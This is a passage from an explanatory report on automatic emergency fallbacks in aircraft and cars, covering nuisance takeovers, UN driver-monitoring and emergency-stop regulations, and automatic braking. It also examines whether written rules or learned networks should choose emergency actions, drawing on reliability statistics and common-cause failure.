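| Method | Replay of recorded Cessna 172 flights | Test flights in a research aircraft |
| Information on the aircraft's motion | Partly estimated from position broadcasts | Sensor data on board |
| Amount of flying | 8,241 segments, 3,377 hours | 53 sorties, 61.3 hours |
| Nuisance result | Activations in 34% of segments | Low |

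The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the flight tests were short. At two activations per hour, the test aircraft would have had about 120 activations, too many to be described as low. The software version, the quality of the data and the type of flying could each explain part of the gap. Nobody ran both versions on the same flights, so the reports do not show how much each factor contributed.

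The replay is better evidence than the test flights of what ordinary pilots do, but worse evidence of how the system behaves with real sensors. A manufacturer would need both kinds of evidence, preferably from running the final software in the background on many ordinary flights before connecting it to the controls.

### What a false takeover costs

Whether a nuisance rate of 30 per cent is acceptable in a system that prevents nearly every crash into terrain depends on how rare those crashes are.

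Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in a million would otherwise hit terrain, that the system prevents 98.5 per cent of these crashes, and that 30 per cent of flights contain a false takeover. A million flights then yield about one save and at least 300,000 flights with a false takeover. If *h* is the chance that a false takeover causes a crash, and each affected flight has only one, the system saves more aircraft than it costs only if:

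300,000 × *h* < 0.985

The value of *h* must be below about 3.3 in a million. Some flights would have several false takeovers, which makes the limit stricter. Hook and colleagues found 0.82 activations per segment on average, and at that rate the limit falls to about 1.2 in a million per takeover.

The assumed crash rate is close to an estimate from published figures. LeClair and colleagues give a baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for US general aviation, which covers most private and training flights. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground-collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2 per cent of fatal accidents. Together these give about 2.6 preventable fatal accidents per million hours, or about one per million segments of the length in the Van Nuys data, which averaged 25 minutes.

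A false takeover high above the ground might only cause an unexpected climb. But most of the activations in the replay came near runways, and Hook and colleagues warn that a sudden manoeuvre during take-off or landing could endanger the aircraft. It would also be very hard to show that the risk of a crash is low enough. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3.3 in a million false takeovers cause a crash, an operator would need to observe about 900,000 false takeovers without a crash.

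Reducing the nuisance rate raises the limit on *h* far more than improving protection does. Perfect protection would raise it only from 3.28 to 3.33 in a million. If only one flight in 1,000 had a false takeover, the limit would rise to about one in 1,000, and about 3,000 harmless takeovers would be enough to show that *h* is below it.

### Crashes that the system itself causes

LeClair and colleagues wrote their report as a roadmap for certifying Auto GCAS in light aircraft. It is a proposal to the FAA and does not set policy. They argue that preventing crashes is not enough if the system also causes some, a lesson they take from the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software contributed to two fatal crashes. Their measure of the overall effect is the risk ratio, borrowed from systems that prevent mid-air collisions:

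risk ratio = risk of collision with the system ÷ risk of collision without it

The system makes flying safer if the ratio is below one and more dangerous if it is above one. The risk with the system has three parts: collisions it was never designed to prevent, failed rescues, and "induced" collisions, in which a takeover endangers an aircraft that was safe.

In the example above, failed rescues contribute 0.015 crashes per million flights. If one false takeover in a million causes a crash, false takeovers add 0.3 crashes per million flights, and the risk ratio is about 0.32. If ten in a million do, they add 3, and the ratio rises to about 3, so the system would triple the number of crashes even though it prevented 98.5 per cent of those that would have happened without it.

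The roadmap separates two kinds of unneeded takeover. In a "nuisance" activation, the system works as designed but acts too early or when there is no need, and the pilot does not have to intervene to stay safe. An "erroneous" activation results from a fault, such as a mistake in the terrain map or the predicted path, and may lead to a crash unless the pilot steps in. The proposed limits reflect the difference:

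| Event | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation, cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuisance activation, continuous flight at the lowest permitted clearance in mountains | 1 in 10 |
| Failure to clear terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 in 100,000 |

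The two activations per hour in the Van Nuys replay are 20 times the highest nuisance rate in this table.

The limits on erroneous activations are high compared with the number of accidents the system could prevent. The en-route limit of one in 100,000 hours equals ten per million, compared with about 2.6 preventable accidents per million. By this rough comparison, a system that only just met the en-route limit would do more harm than good if more than about a quarter of its dangerous activations ended in a crash. At the limit for airport areas, that threshold falls to about one in 40. So a system could meet the limits and still have a risk ratio above one, unless pilots nearly always stopped a faulty takeover in time.

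### Letting the pilot override the machine

For this reason, the roadmap requires that the pilot be able to disconnect the system and take manual control immediately, probably with the normal autopilot-disconnect button. It also recommends keeping Auto GCAS separate from the autopilot's own limits, so that a faulty command can produce only a normal autopilot manoeuvre and the pilot has more time to react. LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to respond correctly to a faulty takeover in clear daylight, even at fairly low altitude. In cloud, a pilot would first have to check other instruments to find out whether the takeover was a mistake, so they classify a faulty takeover there as hazardous.

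The F-16 system has an override too. An unconscious pilot can't use it, but a disoriented one could cancel a correct recovery because it feels wrong. Removing the override would prevent that mistake but would also leave a healthy pilot unable to stop a faulty takeover. Keeping the override is consistent with ranking "do no harm" above "prevent collisions".

LeClair and colleagues also argue that a machine should not take over if a human pilot would avoid the terrain more often. A pilot with ten seconds left and a clear view will probably recover unaided. With one second left, an average pilot probably won't, and even an imperfect autopilot may have a better chance.

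*Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes a US Marine Corps system for older F/A-18 Hornets that gives the pilot a chance to act first. It sounds and displays warnings, and takes over only if the pilot has missed them all and there is no time left for a human response. Testers used 16 of the 64 test flights to check for false warnings and recoveries. The system cannot move these aircraft's manual throttles, so it has to recover with whatever engine power the pilot has set.

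## What should a car do when its driver stops responding?

Like the Marine Corps system, cars warn first and take over only if nobody reacts, but they usually have more time. If a driver faints on a motorway with driver assistance on, the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance. It can take several seconds to check whether the driver can still drive and, if not, it has to choose where to stop.

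Three UN regulations cover drivers who stop responding. The EU and many other countries apply them, but the United States does not. The most detailed is *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), which covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible.

### From the first warning to the takeover

Under Regulation 171, the car must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. It has to track the driver's gaze, and may use head position if it cannot make out the eyes or if the head gives an earlier sign. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, each step has a latest permitted time:

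| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | After 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road | After 5 seconds |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 10 seconds later | 3 seconds later |
| Order to take control at once | No separate deadline | 5 seconds after the stronger warning |
| Car starts its emergency response | 10 seconds after the stronger warning | 10 seconds after the stronger warning |
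| Longest total | 25 or 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

A carmaker may act sooner, skip steps or begin with the strongest warning. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 650 metres in 18 seconds and more than a kilometre in 30.

UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, at up to 130 km/h. A notice from the United Nations (2025) made the amendments binding from 26 September 2025, with some changes to the proposed text. In hands-off driving, the deadline for the first eyes-on-road warning shortens as the car goes faster. Between 60 and 130 km/h it is:

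deadline in seconds = 5 − 1.5 × (speed − 60) ÷ 70

The first warning comes after 5 seconds at 60 km/h, 4.1 at 100 and 3.5 at 130. The car still travels further before the warning at high speed, about 126 metres at 130 km/h compared with 83 at 60.

These limits are long for a driver who is merely distracted. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving, which found that glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers had no system holding the lane for them, so the figure may not apply to assisted driving. A warning after every two-second glance would also annoy many drivers who were about to look back anyway.

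Unconsciousness can be harder to detect than distraction. A collapsed driver's hand may stay hooked over the wheel, much as the Waterfall driver's legs stayed on the pedal. Gaze tracking helps if the head drops, but someone can stare straight ahead without taking anything in. For hands-off driving, the 2025 amendments therefore require a warning if the driver's gaze has not moved "for a significant period of time", but they let the manufacturer decide how long that is. UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring relies on physical signs and cannot directly assess whether a driver is paying attention.

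Drivers can stop an unnecessary takeover by steering, and the force needed must not exceed 50 newtons. The amendments also require the assistance to stay disabled for at least 30 minutes after a single emergency response. This discourages people from sleeping or reading at the wheel. But a driver who has fainted and come round can then only continue without assistance, and would be safer not driving.

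### What the three regulations allow

Regulation 171 leaves the stop itself to a "risk mitigation function" under Regulation 79, which covers steering. *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)*, from the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, defines this function as an emergency function that can steer the car for a limited time to bring it to a safe stop in a "target stop area".

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives in place of the driver. Looking away does not then indicate a problem, so the test is whether the driver responds when the car asks them to take over. According to the text published by MarkLines, when the car makes this request it must switch off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else, and it must be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum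 speed to 130 km/h and added rules on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

| Regulation | What it covers | What the driver must do | If the driver does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | Steering, including the emergency function | Depends on the system in use | The car may steer to a target stop area |
| 157 | Automated lane keeping | Take over when asked | The car comes to a stop |
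| 171 | Driver assistance | Watch the road throughout | Warnings, then the Regulation 79 function |

Under Regulation 171, if a car's assistance can propose or start lane changes, its emergency function must also be able to change lanes on a motorway. The original text directs the car towards a slower lane or an emergency lane where that is possible and safe. The 2025 amendments also require the system to choose a stopping place that minimises risk, given its abilities, the traffic and the road. A car that can only keep its lane may stop in that lane.

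Regulators have expanded these rules without much field evidence. A second set of amendments to Regulation 171 passed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries then had six months to object, so the amendments were not yet in force in early December. ETSC criticised them in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) because they let cars overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation.

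The meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) shows that China's delegate asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the last one. The chair welcomed safety data from any delegation. Norway also had reservations about the new version because it might bring assistance too close to automated driving while the driver remained responsible.

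### Stop in the lane or reach the roadside?

Stopping in the lane is simpler than pulling over to the roadside because the car only has to keep following its lane and slow down, but it then becomes an obstacle in moving traffic. Pulling over removes most of that danger but adds a risk while the car is moving to the roadside.

| | Stop in the lane | Move to the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| What the car must perceive | Its own lane and the traffic ahead | Also the traffic beside and behind it, the other lanes, and whether there is a hard shoulder with free space |
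| Main risk during the manoeuvre | A following driver notices too late that the car is slowing | A collision while changing lanes, or leaving the road where there is no shoulder |
| Main risk once stopped | Traffic in the same lane hits the car | Passing traffic drifts onto the shoulder |

Some Subaru models already stop in their lane if the driver loses consciousness, and the company is developing a system that pulls over instead. News On Japan's *Subaru Unveils Advanced Driver Assistance System* reports that in a demonstration on 18 October 2026, an experimental car detected that something was wrong with the driver, left its lane and stopped at the roadside. Subaru plans to sell the system by the end of the decade. The demonstration shows that the manoeuvre is possible, but gives little evidence of how the car would cope with heavy traffic or a blocked shoulder.

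Seeing far enough backwards is one of the harder parts. Regulation 171's rule for ordinary assisted lane changes gives an idea of the distances. An approaching vehicle in the next lane must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never shrink below the distance the car covers in one second. If the car's sensors have already tracked that vehicle for a second, the rule assumes that its driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the car begins to cross the line. For a car at a steady speed *v* and a faster vehicle approaching at speed *u*, both in metres per second, the gap needed in metres is:

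gap = 0.4 × (*u* − *v*) + (*u* − *v*)² ÷ 6 + *v*

The first term is the ground the other vehicle gains before it brakes, and the second is what it gains while braking. The last is the one-second gap that must remain. With a vehicle approaching at 130 km/h, the results are:

| Speed of the car changing lanes | Gap needed behind it |
|---|---|
| 110 km/h | 38 metres |
| 80 km/h | 60 metres |
| 40 km/h | 125 metres |

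If the sensors detect no vehicle approaching from behind, the car must assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. The emergency manoeuvre follows Regulation 79 instead of this rule, but the geometry is the same. A car that brakes hard before moving towards the shoulder needs to detect traffic much further behind it than one that changes lanes while still moving with the traffic.

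Whether moving over is worth the risk depends on how well the car changes lanes. Let *L* be the chance that another vehicle hits the car if it stops in its lane, *S* the same chance on the shoulder, and *c* the chance of a crash in each lane change. With *n* lane changes to make, and all these chances small, moving over is safer if:

*n* × *c* < *L* − *S*

Suppose *L* is 2 per cent, *S* is 0.2 per cent and the car has to make two lane changes. Moving over is safer if each lane change ends in a crash less than 0.9 per cent of the time. A car with good all-round sensors should manage that easily, but one that cannot detect traffic behind it might not.

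When delegates debated the Regulation 79 function, the carmakers' representative said existing systems could already change lanes in an emergency, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain's expert saw benefits but was unsure how robust the communication between car and driver would be. Norway's expert supported the systems and asked what risks they carried, while Sweden's was still considering their effect on traffic safety.

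Regulation 171 itself also has a gap. When the assistance reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it must go into stand-by and notify the driver. This makes little sense during an emergency stop, when the driver is not responding. A May 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would exempt a car that is already responding to an unavailable driver.

### Learned perception, written procedure

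The regulations do not specify how a car should find a driver's eyes in a camera image. Carmakers usually train a neural network to do this, as they do to detect lanes and other vehicles. The written procedure of timers, warnings and limits therefore relies on what these networks detect.

An inspector can use a stopwatch to check that the car responds within ten seconds of the stronger warning, but has to know when the response began. In November 2025, France proposed that manufacturers supply an objective way to determine this. Inspectors could then check the warnings, hazard lights and indicators against that moment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025).

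No such test can show that the network will recognise every collapsed driver, whatever their face, posture, glasses or lighting. The written procedure cannot make up for a missed detection, because the eye timer starts only when the network detects that the driver is looking away. If the network mistakes a slumped driver for an attentive one, the car may never give the first eye warning. Hand sensing is an independent check in ordinary assisted driving, but hands-off driving removes much of that protection.

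### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the most widespread emergency fallback in cars. Like Auto GCAS, it responds to the danger ahead, not the driver's condition. Any car approved under Regulation 171 must have it, and the driver assistance system must not suppress its braking.

Written rules again set the sequence. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) defines a warning phase followed directly by an emergency braking phase, which starts when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². Identifying obstacles is a perception task, and in camera-based systems a learned network usually performs it.

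Regulation 171 treats a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. For a car closing on an obstacle at speed *v*, that point comes at a distance of:

distance = *v*² ÷ (2 × 5)

At a closing speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared has to start braking 40 metres from the obstacle, two seconds before it would hit. At 40 metres per second, it has to start 160 metres away, four seconds before. At double the speed, the system therefore has to judge an object four times as far away, when it is harder to tell a stopped lorry from a bridge or a vehicle in the next lane on a bend. In the extra two seconds, the driver may also brake or the obstacle may move away.

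Engineers can reduce false braking by making the system wait longer before it brakes, and late braking is still useful. A car travelling at 40 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² for only the last 40 metres will still crash, but it loses 40 per cent of its kinetic energy first. A fighter that pulls up too late gains much less, so waiting is easier to justify in a car than in an aircraft.

Drivers have complained about false braking for years. Besides the eleven French drivers who took legal action, hundreds of owners of one Nissan model have reported their cars braking for no reason, according to an earlier headline in The Drive, a US motoring site. These complaints show that drivers see a problem, but not how often false braking happens. Calculating a rate would require knowing how far all the cars with the system drove and how many false stops went unreported, and checking that each reported stop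 really was false.

A US rule issued in 2024 requires new cars to have more robust emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, from 1 September 2029. In late November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The tests would cover speeds of up to 90 mph for possible collisions with moving vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. Cars would also have to detect and report faults in the system, and brake more reliably in the dark.

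Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" and that the extra time would make the systems reliable and trusted. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group also found it odd that the same department was speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

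Both sides could be partly right. A system that brakes from 90 mph has to decide at long range, where false alarms are most likely, and a false stop at that speed is dangerous. But each year of delay puts millions of new cars on the road that don't have to meet the standard, and they will stay there for a long time. Choosing between the dates requires estimating how many crashes the stricter standard would prevent and how many false stops two more years of work would remove. Neither statement Perez quotes includes such an estimate. One compromise would be to keep the 2029 date for lower speeds, where the decision is easier, and delay only the most demanding tests.

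Emergency braking does not complete a minimal risk manoeuvre. Regulation 171 forbids the assistance system from driving off again by itself after an emergency stop, so if the driver is unconscious, the car stays where it is until somebody helps.

### When the car keeps driving

Stopping is not always best for the driver. A car that can drive itself might get someone having a heart attack to a hospital sooner than an ambulance could reach them on the hard shoulder. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a largely learned system that can follow a route through a city, but Tesla sells it as driver assistance, so the driver is supposed to supervise it throughout.

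The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews reported several US cases in which FSD had helped drivers who suddenly fell ill get to hospital, and had saved a life. The case in the headline of *開車開到失去意識！特斯拉自駕神救援狂飆送醫* (沈, 2026) concerned a driver who lost consciousness.

Whether the driver was awake matters a great deal. A driver with chest pain who chooses a hospital and keeps watching the road is using the assistance more or less as intended. If the driver has passed out, the car is driving unsupervised, which its maker says it must not do. Under Regulation 171, the car would have to stop when the driver did not respond to its warnings. Continuing to drive looks like a rescue when the car reaches a hospital, but it is a failure of driver monitoring when the car carries a sleeping driver along a motorway, as in the Chinese case of November 2026.

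These stories show that a learned system can complete such a drive, but not how often it would, because people tell stories about successes far more readily than about failures. A survivor can post a video or talk to a reporter. If the car crashes and the driver dies, investigators may never learn that the driver fell ill first, so they would record the crash as an ordinary accident.

Suppose, for example, that the system succeeds in half of all such emergencies, that one success in five reaches the news, and that one failure in fifty is recognised and reported as a failure of this kind. Out of 1,000 emergencies, 100 of the 500 successes and 10 of the 500 failures would become public. Anyone counting only the public cases would find a success rate of 91 per cent, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

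Calculating a success rate requires a record of every time a driver became unresponsive with the system on, whatever happened next. Tesla is best placed to compile one because its cars record data as they drive. Even a high rate would not show that driving on is better than making a controlled stop and calling emergency services. A fair comparison would look at the outcomes of both options for similar patients at a similar distance from a hospital, and would have to include the people outside the car.

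### Two cars stationary in live lanes

Popa reported in September 2026 that the news site Electrek had matched the two fatal crashes involving stationary Teslas with driver assistance engaged to the company's filings with the US regulator. Both cars were 2020 Model 3s hit from behind on motorways. On 6 October 2025, at about 9.25 p.m., a lorry in Florida knocked one of them into a second lorry on Interstate 4, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a Ford F-350 pickup hit the other across its whole rear end in Mesa, Arizona, also killing the Tesla's driver.

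Tesla blacked out the description of events, the software version and the operating-area field in both filings as confidential business information. The cars may have stopped because their drivers no longer responded, but they may also have braked for something that was not there, the drivers may have braked themselves, or something may have broken down. The remedy would depend on the cause. If the drivers had become unresponsive, the crashes would be evidence for moving to the roadside, as Subaru plans to do. If the cars had braked for nothing, the stops would be nuisance activations, and choosing a better stopping place would not address the problem.

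European buyers face a similar lack of information. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026 and kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. The approval means the authority was satisfied with the car's response to an unresponsive driver, but outsiders cannot check the evidence.

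## Why are written rules usually preferred for emergencies?

In nearly every fallback described so far, written rules choose the action, even where a neural network finds the road or the driver's eyes. Engineers have five main reasons for this:

- They can trace written requirements to code and test them.
- Emergencies are rare, so there is little data for training or testing a network.
- Conditions are most likely to differ from the training data when something has gone wrong.
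- People nearby can predict a fixed response.
- A simple, separate device is less likely to share the fault that disabled the main system.

On closer inspection, several of these reasons favour simplicity more than they favour written rules.

### From requirement to code

No system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful, according to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). Written rules make explicit claims easier because they can set exact limits, such as Piper's minimum runway length for Autoland. An engineer can find the code that applies such a limit and test it with runways one foot too short and one foot longer than necessary. These tests are effective because programming errors are more common at limits and boundaries, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of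 Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022).

A network that learned to choose runways from examples contains no line of code for runway length. Its developers can test it on thousands of runways and report how often it chose well, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that accuracy scores provide limited evidence about the safety of the whole machine. Some systems learn to maximise a score called a reward, and Alves and colleagues warn that a badly expressed reward can produce behaviour that nobody intended.

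But a rule can pass every test and still rest on a false assumption about the world. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor checked whether the data reaching the instruments was physically plausible, and it treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of an electronic fault. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main flight displays for a while when the pilots most needed them. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the monitor did exactly what its requirements specified. Checking the code against those requirements would therefore have revealed no error.

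Mathematical proof has the same weakness. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee derived from a model of a machine no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

Large sets of rules can also be too complicated for anyone to check completely. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations. The main protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, contains about 100,000 lines of code. According to Littlewood and Rushby, nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct, so the required failure rate was no more than one in 1,000 demands. Traceability is therefore a strong reason to choose a short set of rules over a large network, but it gives little reason to prefer 100,000 lines of code to a small network with a few inputs.

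### What a record without failures proves

Autoland has handled only one real emergency, so a network trained only on real activations would have had one example to learn from, and its developers would have had none left for testing.

Suppose a fallback handles *n* independent emergencies without failing, and let *p* be its true failure rate. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

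(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, *n* successes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, because an unseen side effect may still exist.

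| Record without failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 emergency | 95% |
| 10 emergencies | 26% |
| 300 emergencies | 1% |
| 3,000 emergencies | 0.1% |
| 3 billion hours | 1 in a billion per hour |

The approximation is poor for very small numbers, so the first two rows use the exact formula. Autoland's landing near Denver shows only that its success rate is above 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508 that also gives the figures of 300 demands and three billion hours.

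Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Two papers from the early 1990s explain what this means for software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

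*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers what an assessor with no earlier opinion should conclude from a test without failures. By its calculation, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test starts.

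Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command-and-control system in which testing for nearly 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

These limits apply to both programmed and learned systems, which differ in what else an assessor knows about them. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that earlier knowledge is especially valuable when nobody has yet seen a failure, and that deliberately cautious bounds can be counterproductive when people base decisions on them. For instance, the 95 per cent bound for Autoland is far too pessimistic as an estimate because it ignores hundreds of test landings and what engineers know about autopilots. An assessor can draw on more such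 knowledge for a reactor trip, which depends on gravity and a few setpoints, than for a new neural network.

Daniels and Tudor object to counting failure-free hours for software at all. The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, but a program's behaviour can depend on its past and its surroundings. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016 and run correctly for 35,040 hours before failing. Engineers also have to restart the count whenever they change the software, unless they can show that the earlier results still apply. Retraining a network changes it throughout, so a developer who retrains every few months may never have a long record for any version.

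### Can simulation supply the missing emergencies?

Developers can simulate emergencies that almost never happen, and this approach suits a fallback well because a fallback is so seldom needed. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system to their one-in-a-billion standard if each test took a tenth of a second. Testing would take more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs per second in service, but 16 days for one that receives a single input per month.

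A whole emergency landing takes longer to test than a single input, but running thousands of tests is still practical. If a simulator runs a 20-minute landing 1,000 times faster than real time, it can complete 3,000 landings in an hour. If none failed, that would be enough to bound the failure rate at one in 1,000.

This bound applies only to the emergencies that the simulator represents correctly. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious way to allow for doubtful assumptions, which is to count the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. For a simulator, this gives:

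real failure rate ≤ failure rate in simulation + share of real emergencies that the simulator gets wrong

If 5 per cent of real emergencies involve something missing from the simulator, such as ice on the wings, the upper bound on the failure rate in real emergencies is still about 5 per cent after a million perfect simulated landings. After the first few thousand runs, improving the simulator lowers that bound more than running it again.

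Engineers who write rules also depend on simulation, as in the 60,000 simulated situations for the light-aircraft ground-collision system, but mostly to test and adjust a manoeuvre they already understand. A learned controller may get all its behaviour from the simulator, including any behaviour that works only because of a mistake in the simulator. If its developers then test it in the same simulator, they will not find that mistake.

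### When everything is unusual at once

Distribution shift is a particular problem for emergency systems because the event that disables the operator often also changes the conditions. Smoke that makes a pilot pass out can also cover a camera lens. When a driver faints, the car may drift across a lane marking, so its cameras record the road from an angle that was rare in training.

A good average score can hide this weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that a network misjudges 0.1 per cent of ordinary scenes and 20 per cent of unusual ones:

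| | Share of unusual scenes | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday driving | 1% | 0.3% |
| Emergencies | 50% | 10% |

The same network is more than 30 times as likely to make an error in an emergency, although nothing about it has changed.

The network may also fail to detect that it is in conditions it was not trained for. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, give the example of a vision system trained on summer images that behaves differently when the leaves change colour, because it had learned to rely on irrelevant details. They add that a learned model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions absent from its training data, and that its estimates of its own uncertainty get worse as conditions move further from that data. The paper describes their company's product, which places written checks around learned models, so they have an interest in this conclusion,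 but they cite earlier research by others for the point about uncertainty.

Written rules can fail in unfamiliar conditions too. The monitor on Flight 903 worked until the aircraft rolled faster than its designers had thought possible. Grosvenor and colleagues themselves call rule-based systems brittle in open worlds, where events can occur that the rules don't cover. An engineer who doesn't think of a hazard will leave it out of both the rules and the simulator.

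To guard against the unexpected, mechanical engineers can design a beam for twice its expected load and be fairly confident that it will carry any smaller load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no equivalent safety margin, because a particular combination of ordinary inputs can make it fail without any gradual build-up of stress. This is true of large programs as well as neural networks.

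The fallbacks least exposed to distribution shift depend on very few things. A reactor's control rods, for example, fall under gravity in any season. A car that has to stop on the hard shoulder needs a more complex fallback because it must first find the shoulder. Written rules for recognising a road in a camera image would probably cope with bad weather no better than a network trained on many examples of it.

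### Can people predict what the machine will do?

An emergency manoeuvre affects other people, such as the air traffic controller clearing a runway or the driver in the car behind. If the machine always responds the same way, these people can learn in advance what it will do. Pilots can practise for the manoeuvre, and a manual can describe it in a page.

Alves and colleagues warn that, as aircraft automation takes on more decisions, the crew's and the machine's assessments of the aircraft's condition may diverge. A pilot who thinks the engines are working properly will not understand why the autopilot is heading for the nearest field. A fixed response might reduce this confusion, but Alves and colleagues do not test this.

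Even a fixed rule can be hard to predict from outside the aircraft. Autoland always makes the same choice from the same data, but a controller cannot work out its weighted sum for every airport in range. People near Denver knew where the King Air was going because it broadcast its destination by radio, which a learned system could also do.

Announcing a plan helps only if the machine then follows it. Autoland stops evaluating other airports once it reaches the final approach fix, and engineers could impose the same written rule on a learned planner. Predictability is therefore a good reason to require a machine to announce its plan clearly and commit to it at a set point, but it depends less on whether written rules or a learned planner chose the plan.

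### Will the fallback share the fault?

A backup is useless if whatever disabled the main system disables it too, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The obvious defence is to make the two systems as different as possible. The Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, has a second, hard-wired protection system that needs no software, and either system can shut down the reactor.

If each of two systems fails on one demand in 1,000, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that both will fail together on only one in a million. This is correct only if their failures are independent, and two systems tend to find the same situations difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of demands are hard, and that each system fails on one in ten of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each still fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. But even if their failures on hard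 demands are independent, the two will fail together on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

demands, which is 100 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

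Littlewood and Rushby propose a different way to assess a backup. They suggest making it so simple that engineers can plausibly claim it has no design faults at all, and then estimating the chance that this claim is wrong. A conservative limit on the chance that both systems fail is:

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *A* × *B*

*C* is the chance of a common-cause failure, *A* is the chance that the main system fails for other reasons, and *B* is the chance that the backup has a fault. *A* and *B* can be multiplied here because whether the backup has a fault does not depend on which demand occurs or how hard the situation is.

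With their example values of 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *A* and 1 in 100 for *B*, the limit is about 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from *C*. If engineers improved both *A* and *B* to 1 in 10,000, the limit would still be about 1 in 100,000, because *C* alone contributes that much. Littlewood and Strigini cite a similar caution in British nuclear guidelines of the time, which barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

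This is the best of the five arguments for written rules, because it is hard to justify a claim that a large network is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby would want a precise specification and a proof that the software meets it, and Zheng and colleagues report that such proofs run into severe difficulties with large networks. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that checking a separate fallback does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the check when they change the main controller.

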